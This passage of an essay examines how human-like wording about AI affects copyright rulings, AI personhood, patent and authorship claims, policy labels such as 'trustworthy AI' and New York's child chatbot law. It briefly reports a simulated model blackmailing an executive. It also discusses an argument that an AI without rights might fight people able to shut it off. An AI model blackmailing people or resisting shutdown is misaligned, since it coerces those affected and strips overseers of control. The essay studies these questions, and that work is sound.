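- **First factor.** Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that does the same. The court found this "minimally transformative, at best", even though ROSS never showed the headnotes to its users. ROSS also relied on earlier software cases that had allowed copying where it was necessary. But it could have based its questions on millions of free court opinions, and had used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".
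- **Second factor.** This slightly favoured ROSS, because the headnotes were published and largely factual.
- **Third factor.** ROSS pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court held that this was still more than it needed, and that each headnote is a complete work.
- **Fourth factor.** ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw in Westlaw's own market.

The court's main objection was that ROSS had used a competitor's work to build a replacement for it. Comparing the program to a human learner would not have answered that objection, even though a judge who wanted to rule for ROSS could easily have done so. The judge could have compared it to a law student who reads headnotes to learn how to find cases and never shows them to a client, which would have been at least as apt as Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren. The word "learn" itself had no legal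 effect in the ruling either.

Together, the rulings support a narrower claim than Smit's. A comparison with human learning can lead a judge to overlook a relevant difference, as Alsup arguably did with the scale of a model's output, but none of these rulings clearly came out differently because of the comparison. Smit may be right that metaphors work unconsciously, but if so, a judge's published reasons are poor evidence for or against their influence. The comparison could matter more in a closer case, or in settlement talks, where lawyers have to guess how a judge will see the facts.

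The ROSS decision's effect on chatbots is uncertain, because ROSS's program only retrieved existing passages and generated no text. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the decision is a bad sign for companies that make generative systems. Madigan was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of both fair use and merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, lawyers expect the parties in pending cases about generative AI to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. Judges in those cases will have to decide what a chatbot is for, which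 is harder than deciding the purpose of a search engine advertised as an alternative to Westlaw.

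## Could human-centred wording lead to an algorithm being given rights?

In the copyright cases, everyone treated the model as a company's property. But some critics of human-centred wording fear that legislators or judges may eventually give software its own rights.

Lawmakers have given companies rights because this is convenient for the people who own and deal with them, and have given animals some legal protection because people think animals can suffer. Only the second reason depends on what the entity can feel, so human-centred wording ought to matter more to arguments of that kind.

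### Persons without minds

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law. Human beings are "natural persons", and companies are "juristic" or artificial ones. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and sue a supplier in its own name. If it can't pay its debts, its creditors usually can't take the shareholders' houses. The law can treat a company this way without anyone believing that it has a mind.

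Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, note that historians traditionally credit the idea of a non-human legal person to Pope Innocent IV. In a commentary of about 1250, he used the term *persona ficta* (fictitious person) to explain how a monastery could have rights although it had no soul. Legal rights have since extended well beyond monasteries and companies. In India a Hindu idol can own property, and in 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human guardians to act for it.

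Legal persons don't all have the same rights. A company can own land but can't vote or marry. Anyone who proposes to make software a legal person therefore has to specify which rights and duties it would have, a step people often skip in public debate.

### The case for including software

The law professor Lawrence Solum set out much of the debate in 1992, when he asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that a program couldn't compensate the people it harmed, to which Solum replied that it could be insured. Another was that it couldn't use judgement when something unexpected happened. Solum thought that would depend on how capable AI became. He treated constitutional rights, such as free speech, as a separate question, and only that question required him to discuss consciousness and feelings at length.

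Later writers rely heavily on the comparison with companies. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen argued that organisations and AI systems both have complex formal structures and can outlast the people who created them. Claudio Novelli argued in 2022 that legal personhood suits AI because AI decisions are hard to predict and affect many people, and that a defined status would clarify everyone's obligations.

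A more practical argument is that legal personhood could help people harmed by AI get compensation. Suppose an AI agent empties a customer's bank account. One company trained the model, another built the agent, a third supplied the payment tool and a fourth deployed the agent. The customer may not be able to prove which company was careless. If the agent were a legal person with money or insurance, the customer could sue it instead.

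The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a different argument, based on safety. They argue that an advanced AI system with no legal rights would have little to lose by fighting people who could switch it off, but would have more to gain from cooperating if it could own property and make enforceable contracts. As AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains, this reasoning doesn't require consciousness. A system with goals needs resources to pursue them, so the prospect of losing its money or access to computers might deter it even if it felt nothing.

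The argument requires the system to have lasting goals and to change its behaviour when it faces a penalty. A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a fine could affect its behaviour only if somebody put the threat in its input or trained it to respond to such threats. AI Frontiers accepts that nobody yet knows when legal incentives would work on an AI system, and doubts that today's language models should have legal personhood.

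### The case against

S. M. Solaiman objected in 2017 to the comparison with companies because a company represents human beings, who make its decisions and benefit from its profits. A fine deters a company because its directors and shareholders fear losing their jobs or money. An AI system that acted for itself would have no such people to deter.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned the same year that companies could use artificial persons as liability shields. A company could assign its riskiest work to a robot that was legally a separate person and owned almost nothing. People the robot injured would win their case but collect very little. Something similar happened to creditors of the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin. The council ran out of money in the 1980s, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and Britain's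 highest court held that the creditors couldn't recover the debts from its member states because the council was a separate legal person.

Legislators could prevent this by requiring every artificial person to carry insurance, or by making its owner pay when it can't. But they could impose the same duties on the owner directly. Most countries require drivers to have insurance, which compensates accident victims without anyone treating the car as a person. The argument about who pays identifies a real difficulty for victims, but its most serious problem seems to me to be that personhood is an indirect way to solve it.

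Hoel and Aguirre worry more about power than liability. They argue that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Software is easy to copy and could use property and contracts to build up wealth. AI Frontiers opposes banning AI personhood but raises the same problem with voting, since one company could create enormous numbers of digital voters.

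The history of companies gives some support to this slippery-slope argument, though such arguments are often weak. For commercial reasons, lawmakers allowed companies to own property and make contracts. In 2010 the US Supreme Court held that companies also had a constitutional right to spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising. Their rights expanded this far without anyone concluding that companies have feelings.

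### Fictions and metaphors

If legal personhood needs no mind, officials who write about "trustworthy AI" could defend the wording by saying they mean trustworthy in the sense that a company can be, as something with obligations that it can breach. Ophelia Deroy, who also worked on the experiment with "trustworthy" car software, accepts this defence only under two conditions. Officials must state in the text that they are using the word by analogy with legal persons, and the benefits of the fiction must outweigh its drawbacks and risks. She finds that most official texts that use the word don't meet the first condition, and she leaves the second to legal experts.

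Even if both conditions held, the defence would cover only a few words. Legal personhood would make it accurate to write that an AI system "owns", "owes" or "breached a contract". It wouldn't make "understands" or "feels" any more accurate, just as incorporating a business doesn't give it feelings.

Smit argues that metaphors influence copyright rulings, and distinguishes them from legal fictions, which lawmakers adopt knowingly. For example, American law treats an employer as the author of what its employees write, but everyone involved knows that an employee did the writing. A metaphor is riskier because people can take it literally without noticing. Someone who hears often enough that a model "learns" may stop asking whether it learns in the way that matters to the case.

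The difference between a legal fiction and a metaphor taken literally affects how far a status can spread. Legislators decide which rules a fiction carries over, so they can let a company own land but not vote. People who take a metaphor literally may assume that everything carries over, so that a system which "wants" things must have interests, and therefore rights. Fictions can spread too, as corporate political speech shows, but judges then have to defend each extension in public.

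### Europe's "electronic persons"

The best-known proposal for AI personhood came from the European Parliament. In a February 2017 resolution, it asked the European Commission to consider a long-term legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament listed this idea alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, so its main purpose was to compensate victims.

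The resolution nevertheless opened with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, and referred to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. This makes it one of the more plausible examples of human imagery encouraging a legal proposal. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics published an open letter against electronic personhood. They said the idea overestimated robots' abilities and reflected a view of robots distorted by science fiction. They also argued that the status couldn't be modelled on natural persons, because a robot would then have human rights such as dignity. Nor could it be modelled on companies, they argued, because companies have people who run them.

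The Commission never proposed the status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself recommended that any new liability law should start by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. The phrase "electronic person" may have hurt the proposal by leading critics to talk about robots' human rights when supporters mostly wanted to talk about compensation.

### Stephen Thaler's machines

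The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years asking patent and copyright offices around the world to recognise his software as an inventor and an author. He named one system DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", which is an example of what McDermott's paper called a wishful mnemonic. Thaler wanted to list DABUS as the inventor but own the patents himself.

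Stephen Thaler won briefly in Australia, where Justice Jonathan Beach ruled in 2021 that an AI system could be an inventor. Part of Beach's reasoning was that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher" and "lawnmower", and can refer to a person or a thing. Five judges overturned the decision the following year. This is the clearest case I know of in which the grammar of agency supported a ruling in favour of treating a machine as an inventor, but the ruling gave the machine no rights.

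Thaler has mostly lost elsewhere. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his patent case in April 2023 (Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*). Later that year, the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that only people can be inventors under UK patent law (Managing IP's *AI can’t invent, UK Supreme Court rules*). Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that Thaler had to name a human inventor, but could name himself and add that he had used DABUS. A Swiss court ruled similarly in 2025, according to The Artificial Inventor Project, which runs the test cases. The European Patent Office's appeal board rejected another of Thaler's applications in February 2026. In Canada, he has appealed to the Federal Court, and a decision was expected in 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI inventor coming to Canada*.

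Thaler's copyright cases concern a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In the United States he listed the "Creativity Machine" as its author. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Judge Patricia Millett found that the Copyright Act repeatedly assumes a human author. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a surviving spouse or children, and transferring a copyright requires a signature. Joint authors must also intend to combine their work, and Millett wrote that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything."

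That sentence takes a firm position on a question that philosophers still dispute, but Millett's argument depended little on it. She added that none of these features was essential by itself, since a childless author is still an author, and based her argument on what the Act means as a whole. Evidence that a machine had intentions would have removed one item from her list, but the machine would still have had no lifespan or heirs.

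Thaler also argued that "non-human, artificial persons such as companies" can already be authors, because an employer owns what its employees create. The Copyright Office replied that he had no contract with the Creativity Machine. The statute's wording also counts against him, because it provides that an employer is "considered the author", which is how legislators write when they knowingly create a fiction.

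His own description of the machine hurt his case. On the application, he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". When he later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, the court refused to consider the argument because he hadn't made it to the Copyright Office. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026.

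Thaler also applied for copyright in the same picture in India, this time naming DABUS as the author. In August 2026 the Copyright Office there accepted that the picture was original but held that DABUS was "not a natural or juristic person recognised in law". Under Indian law, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who causes its creation, and the Office decided this was Thaler. He would not agree to amend the application without conditions, so the Office rejected it. On 26 November the Delhi High Court asked the Office to respond to his appeal and scheduled the next hearing for March 2027 (Thyagarajan, in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*).

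### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Another American case is often described as a dispute over whether chatbots have free speech. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and others, including Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims.

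The defendants relied largely on the right of the app's users to receive speech, and didn't claim that the chatbot had rights. A reader can similarly have a right to a book although the book has none. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the defendants to raise their users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She wrote that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech. She also let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product.

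Conway didn't treat the everyday habit of saying that a chatbot "says" things as an answer to the legal question. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce an appeal ruling on it. If another court decides that such output is protected speech, the company that sells the chatbot will benefit first, because it could use the ruling to defend itself against people like Garcia.

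### States that rule out AI personhood

No American state has made an AI system a legal person. According to AI Frontiers, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to prevent this since 2022, and four of those states have enacted them.

| State | Stage | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | No personhood for AI, animals, "environmental elements" or inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | No legal personhood for AI |
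| Utah | Law, 2024 | Government bodies may not grant or recognise legal personhood in AI and other non-humans |
| Tennessee | Law, 2026 | "Person" in state law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House, March 2026 | No personhood for AI |
| Ohio | Bill | AI is not a person and is not to be considered conscious |
| Kentucky | Proposal, September 2026 | AI is not a person and is no shield from criminal liability |

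The early laws had little to do with how people talk about chatbots. Idaho's predates ChatGPT, and its supporters were mainly reacting to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. The text, in *Idaho Legislation*, expressly preserves the status of companies. In Washington State, a legislator introduced a similar bill three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. The bill listed AI with atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather among the things that could not become persons, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). North Dakota's law came after ChatGPT's launch, but only by months. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) described AI at the time as having "no desire to buy property or sue anyone anytime soon".

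Since 2025 the bills have focused on AI itself. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the bills, finds that their sponsors mostly cite religion, liability and child safety. The sponsors of Tennessee's law mentioned chatbots on election ballots, robot chief executives and the deaths of people who had become attached to AI companions (Tennessee House Republican Caucus, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). One wanted to separate AI from "God-created life". The law took effect as a public act in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy. In Oklahoma, the sponsor Cody Maynard said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and mentioned stories of people trying to marry their AI companions (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

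Kentucky's proposal is narrower. Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, wants the law to confirm that AI is not a person (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*) and that people can't escape responsibility for a crime just because they used AI to carry it out (Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). Existing law already supports the second principle, since someone who uses a robot to commit a burglary is still a burglar. In civil law, the tribunal in *Moffatt* made Air Canada pay without any statute on AI personhood.

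AI has no rights under current law, so the main effect of these statutes is to stop judges from recognising any later. Critics object that the laws have no expiry date. The Regulatory Review suggests that Oklahoma could have required its legislature to renew the ban after ten years, which would still have prevented companies from blaming their software in the meantime.

The deeper problem with bills that deny AI consciousness is that whether a machine has experiences is a question of fact, which a vote can't settle. Legislators are entitled to withhold legal personhood because they create it. *Ohio House Bill 469* would establish that no AI system "shall be considered to possess consciousness", yet it defines AI as software capable of "simulating humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving". Its drafters evidently saw no danger in the word "learning", and they were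 probably right, because the bill also excludes AI from its definition of a person.

The laws may also miss the most likely route to something like AI personhood, which is through companies. In the 2010s the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American business law might already allow it. A founder would set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leave, so that the company had no human members. The program would then control a legal person without being one, and nobody would need to believe that it understands anything. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is now exploring a similar entity run entirely by an AI agent. AI Frontiers points out that the state bans don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a company.

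### Does AI deserve protection?

Whether AI systems deserve moral concern is a separate question from whether they should have legal rights. Dogs are legally property in most places, but torturing them is a crime. A company has extensive legal rights, yet nobody thinks dissolving one is cruel. Someone could therefore think that AI systems deserve protection from cruelty but oppose letting them own property. Someone could also support companies run by AI software while thinking that the software feels nothing.

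In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. Business Standard reported that the ban covers only extreme cases and doesn't apply to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic hasn't said that its models can suffer, and The Regulatory Review quotes the company as calling its model's moral status "deeply uncertain".

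A company can reasonably act on such uncertainty. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued in 2023 that people should give some moral weight to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and suggested one in a thousand as a threshold. On this view, an easy precaution can be worthwhile even if it probably protects nothing. But precautions aren't always easy, and a threshold that low might also include many simpler systems.

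Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This argument would still matter if models were conscious, because it concerns how training affects their behaviour. But it applies more to how a company trains its models than to a rule about how customers treat them. Anthropic's ban gives its models no right they could enforce, and the company can withdraw the ban at any time. Anthropic and Microsoft both sell AI, and each has commercial reasons to prefer its own account of it.

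Hoel and Aguirre take a position between these. They don't rule out artificial consciousness, but they think current neural networks are unlikely to have it. They add that even a conscious AI system might not have the right kind of consciousness for human-like rights, which they think require a single, lasting subject that has good and bad experiences. A chatbot may be holding thousands of conversations at once, and it isn't obvious how many subjects that would involve. This is a good objection to treating a chatbot as a person, but a less persuasive one to protecting it from cruelty, because a brief pain would still be bad for whatever felt it.

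### What the public believes

Colombatto and colleagues found that most Americans in their study gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences, but the typical rating was very low. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked the same questions of 838 Americans and of the AI researchers whose forecasts appeared earlier. The median public estimate was a 5% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 30% chance that it would by 2034, both a little higher than the researchers' estimates. More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

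The Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked about rights more directly in its 2023 survey. About one in five people thought that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. People could support such rights while thinking that no sentient AI exists, so the 38% figure doesn't measure support for giving rights to chatbots. The survey also found that 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, which suggests that much of the public would rather avoid the question of rights.

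Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026, and opinions may have changed.

### Wording, behaviour or argument?

None of the wording experiments described earlier measured support for AI rights. The closest result is Dorsch and Deroy's finding that people who read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that such systems care about our well-being. But believing that a machine cares about people is very different from wanting to protect it.

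There is better evidence that a machine's behaviour matters. In a German experiment published in 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues asked people to switch off a small humanoid robot after working with it. With 43 of them, the robot begged to be left on and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen left it on, and the rest took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea. Some of those who left it on may have done so only to be polite, or because they thought it was part of the test.

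People who pity a machine don't necessarily think it should have legal rights. In an American study by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children and teenagers watched an experimenter put a robot in a closet while it protested that this was unfair. Most thought that it had feelings and deserved fair treatment. But they also thought that people could buy and sell it, and that it shouldn't vote or be paid for its work.

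Arguments can change opinions about rights too. In 2020 Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 people about eleven possible rights for future robots and AI systems. Most respondents opposed most of the rights but favoured protection from cruel treatment. Support rose after they read about non-humans that already have rights, such as companies, or read corrections of common misconceptions about the proposal. Framing may therefore matter more here than it did in the experiments on trust, but these texts gave people facts and reasons, which a switch from "processes" to "understands" does not.

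The comparison with companies may therefore strengthen the case for AI rights more than any mental verb, because it shows that a legal person doesn't need a mind. Stories about AI minds have so far led American legislators to oppose those rights. Maynard heard that people wanted to marry their chatbots and were asking whether the chatbots were sentient, and he responded with a bill to deny AI personhood. Oklahoma's House passed it by 94 votes to 2.

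## How does human-centred wording enter policy and regulation?

Human-centred wording usually enters policy as a label that officials repeat without debating it. The best-known example is "trustworthy AI". Such labels are less conspicuous than the bills on AI personhood, which were open attempts to settle what AI is.

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. Their ethics guidelines, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements for a system to count as trustworthy, including human oversight, privacy and technical robustness. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its own principles for "trustworthy AI" the following month. One stated purpose of the EU's AI Act of 2024 is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI.

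The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the European Commission's own experts, wrote that only people can be trustworthy and called "trustworthy AI" a marketing story invented by industry.

### Deroy's case against the label

Ophelia Deroy made a fuller argument in 2023. She aimed it at expert committees and public bodies rather than at companies, which have products to sell, or journalists, who have some freedom in how they write.

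She starts from the premise that trusting someone, unlike relying on them, involves expecting honesty and goodwill. Someone whose trust was misplaced can therefore feel betrayed as well as disappointed, as the philosopher Annette Baier observed. People say "I trust my car", but they usually mean they rely on it, and "my car is trustworthy" sounds odder. A committee that chose "trustworthy" when "reliable" was available needs a reason for doing so.

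Deroy argues that official texts shouldn't call AI systems "trustworthy", because the word implies that they have the intentions or moral sense that trust requires, and philosophers don't agree that any system has them.

A committee could also say that AI will have these qualities soon. Deroy thinks it would need to support that claim with a forecast made by tested methods, such as pooling the judgements of trained forecasters, and she found no such forecast. She dismisses anything more than 50 years away as speculation and doubts that even a 20-year forecast would be reliable.

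Or the word might match how the public thinks. Officials often prefer everyday categories to scientific ones. In many countries, for example, they don't call wine a drug, although it is addictive. Deroy accepts that this can be reasonable if it makes a message easier to follow and benefits the people who read it. But this justification works only if the public thinks of AI as something like a person, and the research she reviews is mixed. People apply gender stereotypes to robots and explain a robot's actions much as they explain a person's. But they return favours less often to an AI than to a human stranger, and stop cooperating when they learn that their partner is a bot.

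### Half-understood beliefs

Deroy suggests that people's ideas about AI don't form a consistent concept at all. She borrows a term from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who used "semi-propositional" for beliefs that people accept without fully understanding what they mean. Someone might agree with all of these statements:

- The driverless car made a mistake.
- A failure is only a mistake if there was an intention behind it.
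- Driverless cars don't really have intentions.

These statements can't all be true. Deroy argues that the person isn't irrational, but has picked up the first statement from companies, journalists and films as the right way to talk about such cars, and has never connected it with their other beliefs. She compares this to believing that the spirits of the dead watch the living while agreeing that watching requires eyes and that spirits have none. She warns that official talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to repeat beliefs of this kind that they can't reason from.

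The example depends on its second statement, which many people would reject. Someone who complains that autocorrect made a mistake means only that it produced the wrong word. If people use "mistake" this way about cars, they haven't contradicted themselves, and there is no half-understood belief to explain. The two explanations would be hard to distinguish in a survey, because people speaking loosely and people with a half-understood belief would both say that the car made a mistake and deny that it had meant to do anything.

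Deroy's idea also weakens her own warning, because a belief cut off from a person's other beliefs should have little effect on what they do. Her later experiment with Dorsch fits this prediction. Readers of the "trustworthy" label agreed more that AI in cars cares about people, but were no more willing to use it.

### How well the argument holds up

That experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that official terms shape public opinion. Few people read the Commission's guidelines, and those who do may not take the title literally. But Deroy's complaint about accuracy doesn't depend on that assumption, since a public body should avoid unsupported claims whether or not anyone believes them.

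The guidelines offer a defence that she doesn't discuss. They apply trustworthiness to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system. On this reading, "trustworthy AI" is short for AI built and run by people who deserve trust, which is close to what Metzinger wanted. "Reliable AI" would also have been too narrow a title, because privacy is one of the seven requirements and a face-recognition system can be reliable while the police use it to track peaceful protesters. "Safe and lawful AI" would have covered more of those requirements without suggesting goodwill.

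Since 2023, researchers have found internal signs that a model registers a statement as false, and have watched a model blackmail an executive in a simulation. These findings make it harder to assume that software can fail people but not deceive them. "Unreliable" seems too weak a word for a system that threatens someone or prints what it registers as untrue. Researchers can now test honesty in at least one sense, but nobody has shown that a model has goodwill, so calling one "trustworthy" in the full sense still assumes something officials don't know.

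### A president on reading and learning

Politicians use human-centred wording more freely than committees do. On 23 July 2025, at the launch of his administration's AI plan, President Trump said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book that their programs had read or studied. He argued that a person who reads a book gains knowledge without breaking copyright law, and that AI must be allowed to read and learn in the same way, though not to copy.

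Judge Alsup had accepted the same comparison a month earlier in *Bartz*, but there is little sign that it changed a rule. The plan published that day didn't mention copyright. Trump also argued that China would not make its companies pay, which has nothing to do with reading. The appeals court in the ROSS case later reached its decision without any such comparison.

### "Agent", "memory" and "decide"

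*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), from Brookings, a research institution in Washington, closely examines the wording of legislation. Brookings accepts that words such as "agent" and "memory" began as technical terms, but argues that policymakers' use of them can suggest that a system thinks like a human or has more independence than its developers gave it. Some statutes go further and refer to tools that "make" important decisions.

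The most practical example is government purchasing. If a contract requires a system to "see an apple", officials have no way to test what they have bought. They need to specify the kind of image, the accuracy required and how many errors they will tolerate. Without these details, a contract to "process images of apples" would be just as useless, because it is equally vague even though it avoids a mental verb.

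Brookings also objects to the phrase "AI makes a decision" because it merges a system's output with what a person or institution then does with it. It wants statutes to use verbs such as "score" and "rank" for the system and to reserve "decide" for the people whose actions have legal effects. It would replace "AI verifies identity" with a sentence naming the contractor that runs the face-matching software.

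The fear that loose verbs such as "decides" will let companies escape responsibility is a prediction about how courts and regulators will read the laws. A law can say that software "decides" and still hold the company liable, and Brookings notes that many state laws already name who must test and monitor a system.

In one European case, the looser use of "decision" helped the public. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A German bank refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because the bank usually can't explain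 how the agency calculated the score. A statute that reserved "decide" for the lender's final act would have strengthened SCHUFA's argument, unless it also regulated scoring.

### Products, search engines and collage tools

In *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, urges people to describe generative AI systems as "products—not people" (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026). For example, people would say that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" instead of saying that it "changed its mind". Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that describing these systems as autonomous suits developers who face lawsuits over users' deaths, because it draws attention away from how those developers designed the product. EPIC has also published a model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill, that would make developers liable for harm caused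 by unsafe chatbots.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji support this by claiming that language models cannot understand anything. Philosophers dispute that claim, and the bill doesn't depend on it. A manufacturer has to pay for a defect, such as faulty brakes in a car, whether or not the product can understand anything.

The word "product" isn't neutral either, because a body of law applies to products. Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, has collected 55 terms for AI and argues that each suggests a different way to regulate it. This account of his work comes from a summary in The Regulatory Review, *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*.

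| Comparison | Rule it suggests |
|---|---|
| AI system as a product | Safety standards and compensation for injured consumers |
| Chatbot as a search engine | Its maker is probably not liable for what it generates |
| Chatbot as a provider of content | Its maker can be liable |
| Image generator as a collage tool | It copies artists' work and may infringe copyright |
| Image generator as an "art inspector" | It studies artists' work, which may be fair use |

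Maas thinks each of these comparisons hides something, though none is simply right or wrong. Regulators who think of AI systems only as products, the word EPIC prefers, may neglect dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system, or harms to basic rights that don't look like consumer injuries.

Maas contends that the term "cyberspace" led the US military to think of the internet as another place to fight, like land or sea, and helped it justify creating Cyber Command. The word may have helped, but a serious breach of the military's classified networks in 2008 was a more direct reason for creating the command.

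The two chatbot comparisons concern Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even partly, for creating or developing the content. A judge therefore has to compare what a chatbot does with that definition, and an analogy with search engines can support an argument about whether it fits but can't settle the question.

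### Words that did change a rule

A single word sometimes decides what the law requires, usually because legislators have defined it. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, amend the definition of "product" to expressly include software. Someone injured by a defective program can therefore claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. EPIC wants a similar result in the United States.

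The AI Act also uses a mental-sounding verb to define its scope, covering only systems that "infer" from their input how to generate an output. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this ability separates AI from ordinary software, so a program that only sorts records by fixed rules falls outside the Act. The guidelines tie "infer" to particular techniques, including machine learning, so nobody has to decide whether the program reasons as a person does.

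The OECD's 2019 definition of AI referred to "human-defined objectives". The OECD removed "human-defined" in 2023, partly because a system can pick up objectives from data without anyone stating them, and the EU followed the new version in its AI Act. The Act places its duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems, though a critic of agentive framing might still object to removing the reference to people. The word "trustworthy" appears in the Act's statement of purpose, but no duty in the Act has been traced to it.

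### New York's ban on seeming human

Legislators have been much more direct about humanlike output. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on chatbots for children on 28 October 2026, as reported by Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. From 1 January 2027, according to the text in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), companies may not provide under-18s with a chatbot that has any of twelve "unsafe" features. The law prohibits features that:

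- suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or feels human emotions, even as a fictional character;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- present output as the chatbot's own opinions or emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- raise the user's emotions without being asked;
- use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session;
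- deceive children about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature";
- simulate companionship or deceive children in other ways that the state's attorney general specifies later;
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help;
- put keeping the user engaged ahead of safety;
- produce sexually explicit material.

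The law's definition of "AI companions" covers almost any general chatbot that can hold a conversation. Adults may use the prohibited features once the company has checked their age. The law exempts firms' internal systems, as well as customer-service and research tools that can't discuss anything else. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data.

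The first version would also have banned "I", "my" and "me", as New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) records. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, an objection from New York's main employers' group, pointed out that a shopping assistant could no longer print "I found three options for you". The final text drops the pronoun ban and the right of injured people to sue, both of which the Council had opposed. But legislators made the rule on flattery stricter. The first version prohibited flattery only if it took priority over the user's safety, and the final one prohibits it altogether.

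Some harmless uses may break the law. In the Council's example, a tutoring program prints "I think you did a great job on that answer", which could count as an opinion or as flattery. A chatbot that plays Hamlet for an English class presents itself as a human character with emotions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

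New York's legislators used human-centred wording in their own definition of AI, which refers to systems that "perceive" environments and make "decisions". This seems unlikely to confuse anyone about responsibility, because the duties fall on the companies. The phrase "non-sentient" could cause more trouble, since it treats an open question as settled. If a teenager asks whether a chatbot has feelings, "nobody knows for certain" is a reasonable answer, but a company might have to justify it in court.

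### Reminders, time limits and emotional dependence

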